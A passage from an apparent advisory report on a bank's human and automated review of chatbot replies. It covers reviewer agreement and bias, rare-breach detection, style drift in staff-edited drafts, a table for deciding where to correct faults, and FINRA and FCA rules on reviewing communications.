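The charts are reliable only if the reviewers' verdicts are, and reviewers can agree poorly about tone, as the two in the study by Zhao and colleagues did. To measure its own reviewers' agreement, the bank should have two people score the same replies without knowing each other's scores, the model version, the week or the filter's verdict. A third person should settle disagreements. The bank should track the two reviewers' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because reviewers who each flag few replies will agree on most replies by chance.

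Reviewers who see a machine's verdict first may follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates at work. They are still a good reason to hide the guard's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own.

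Human reviewers can miss errors in polished AI drafts. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, according to epocrates, and 75% of them considered AI drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The study did not compare these replies with ones that physicians wrote from scratch, but it suggests that human reviewers, like output filters, miss some errors.

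### When breaches are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. They cite experiments in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

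Fatigue may contribute in long sessions, but it isn't the main explanation for this effect. Rarity hardly changed how well people could tell targets from other items, but it made them demand much more evidence before reporting a target, a very large shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average. If a reviewer who catches 82% of breaches and wrongly flags 7% of acceptable replies became more reluctant to flag but no worse at telling the two apart, those figures might fall to 58% and 1.4%. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The evidence also comes from image searches, which differ from reading replies.

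Rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort items into categories without learning whether they were right. They may widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of this kind, in which participants began to count milder symptoms when clear ones became less common. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people receive feedback after each decision.

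The bank's reviewers could therefore make both mistakes. They may overlook a rare recommendation in a long batch of harmless replies, and they may start marking mildly breezy sentences as off-voice once the chatbot has stopped making obvious jokes.

The second mistake can look exactly like release drift. Suppose 4% of replies are off-voice, and reviewers catch 75% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of on-voice replies. They will report 4.0% of all replies as off-voice. If they become stricter and wrongly flag 3% of on-voice replies, the reported rate rises to 5.9%, and the cumulative-sum chart will probably signal within a month, even though the replies have not changed.

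To detect a shift in reviewers' standards, the bank can hide anchor messages in the weekly batch. These are old replies whose ratings several reviewers have already agreed on. If reviewers used to mark 20 of 100 anchors as off-voice and now mark 27, their standard has probably moved. The bank should check the anchor results before it changes the prompt, and replace any anchors that reviewers begin to recognise.

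To reduce missed breaches, reviewers could start each session with 20 practice replies, half of which contain a known breach, and then see the correct answers. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more willing to report rare targets after a short block in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. Nobody seems to have tested this on reviewers of written replies.

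### Editing a draft doesn't fully restore the voice

If staff edit the model's drafts before sending them, the bank might assume that the edited text is in the staff's own voice. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested a similar assumption with 81 people. Each participant chose six writing tasks where personal style mattered, such as wedding vows or an apology. They did some of the tasks without AI. For the others, they supplied the details, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

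The researchers compared the texts with a style embedding. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own writing by about half a standard deviation and away from the model's by slightly less. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editors', with a gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Each edited text was also more like other people's edited texts than like its editor's unaided writing.

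The participants didn't seem to notice, rating their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the embedding's measurements (0.24). The embedding may have picked up features that don't matter to people. It also compared different kinds of text, such as an edited apology with unaided wedding vows, which may have understated how well the editing worked. Nobody asked readers who knew the writers to judge the texts.

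People reviewing AI-drafted customer messages may correct the substance but leave the tone alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which some physicians found the AI drafts "overly nice". In the published examples, physicians changed the substance but kept the pleasantries. Somebody checking a bank reply for a wrong rate could easily leave its tone unchanged too.

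The bank should therefore take its voice samples from messages that staff wrote without a model. If edited drafts become the new samples, the chatbot's next version will imitate text that is partly in the model's style. The staff's standard could then drift with the chatbot, and comparing the two would show no change.

### Where to correct a fault

When reviewers find a fault, the quickest response is to add another line to the prompt, which is how prompts grow until they cause drift themselves. The bank could use this table instead, starting at the top and stopping at the first row that fits:

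| What the bank finds | What to correct |
|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree about whether the reply is faulty | The style guide or the wording of the rule |
| The reply repeats an error or a tone from a source document | The document |
| Code can recognise the fault, such as a banned phrase or a missing sentence | The exact check |
| The reference set reproduces the fault, and a new instruction removes it without causing others | The prompt |
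| The fault survives several versions of the prompt and appears in replies on many subjects | The training data, or the choice of model |

If a guard model passed a reply that breaks a fuzzy rule, the bank should also add that reply to the guard's labelled examples and check whether the guard's written policy covers it.

After any correction, staff should add the original question to the reference set. They should also write a few similar questions and keep them from whoever makes the correction. If the original passes but the similar ones fail, the correction works only for the original wording. When an exact check or new training data makes a prompt instruction unnecessary, the bank should delete the instruction and run the reference set again.

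### What regulators require of people

American brokers work under some of the most detailed rules on human review. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies written messages to ordinary investors by number of recipients. Text that reaches more than 25 of them within 30 days is a retail communication, which a registered principal (a suitably qualified supervisor) must approve before use. Text that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence, which firms may review according to risk. Posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend nor promote anything are also exempt from prior approval.

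According to FINRA's July 2026 notice, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the rule's categories. A reply written for one customer fits the definition of correspondence, but a stock answer sent to thousands looks more like a retail communication. A supervisor would probably have to approve that stock answer in advance if it promotes a product.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* allows firms to send correspondence without reading each message first if they train their staff, document the training, and check that people follow the procedures. The record of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and any action taken on a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A supervisor may delegate the reading but remains responsible for it.

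*FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) advises firms to test AI tools regularly, monitor both prompts and outputs, and keep the records that FINRA requires. Firms are responsible for what they send, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The rule's content standards also change. It bans predictions of investment performance, with a few exceptions, and in October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved another. *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that firms will be able to present projected or targeted returns if they match the message to its audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and record the source of the figures. The exception generally doesn't cover messages to the general public, so it would be of little use for a broker's public chatbot. The firm would still have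 to update its guard's policy and reference set so that reviewers don't flag permitted messages to professional investors.

Britain's Consumer Duty is closer to a savings bank's business. As the Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in July 2023, the duty requires firms to test communications before use where appropriate and to monitor their effects on customers afterwards, but it doesn't require a named supervisor to approve each message. A reference set and a weekly sample fit that approach well, but the bank would also need evidence that customers understand the replies, which reviewers can't supply by reading them.

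### Before publication or afterwards

FINRA has proposed dropping its general requirement for prior approval. Each firm would decide which kinds of retail communication a supervisor must approve before use, and would have to train staff and monitor the communications that don't need approval. FINRA cites the speed and volume of AI-written messages as one reason for the change. The comment period closed on September 11, 2026, and the current requirement applies until FINRA changes it.

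Mannello, an advertising supervisor, supports the proposal in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* because it would let firms concentrate their reviewers where the risk is greatest. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, Gupta argues that a firm should have to show that it controls the system producing the messages, and that the timing of the review is the wrong question. Gupta has a point about chatbots, because approving one reply provides little assurance about later ones if the supplier changes the model in between.

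FINRA's figures suggest that many faults remain after a person has approved a communication. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found that 10% didn't comply. The rules require a supervisor to approve every communication before the firm files it, so a supervisor had presumably approved the ones that didn't comply. The figures don't show how many other faults supervisors had caught, or how serious the remaining ones were.

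Of the 4,501 communications that firms filed before use, 24% didn't comply. New firms, which have to file in advance during their first year, submitted about four-fifths of the faulty ones, and 69% of their filings didn't comply. The 24% rate doesn't show that checking earlier works worse, because the communications filed before use came from different kinds of firm and covered different material than those filed later.

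Reviewing text before it is sent takes less time per customer when many customers receive the same text. One person can check a marketing email for 200,000 recipients in five minutes, but a chat reply goes to only one customer. If the bank sends 25,000 chat replies a week, reading each for a minute would take 417 hours, or about 12 full-time reviewers, and every customer would have to wait. Two people can each score a weekly sample of 400 replies in about 13 hours in total.

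Sampling can't prevent the faults it finds. If the off-voice rate rises from 4% to 6% and the cumulative-sum chart takes 3.2 weeks to signal, the bank will have sent about 1,600 extra off-voice replies by then. It can probably tolerate that many lapses in tone, but 1,600 extra personal recommendations would be a serious compliance failure.

The bank should therefore have a person approve emails, templates and stock refusals before use, and rely on filters and sampling for ordinary chat. It could also hold replies that the guard flags as borderline under rule 3 until an adviser has read them. If a sample contains a recommendation about share funds, the bank can send every reply on that subject to an adviser until it finds the cause.
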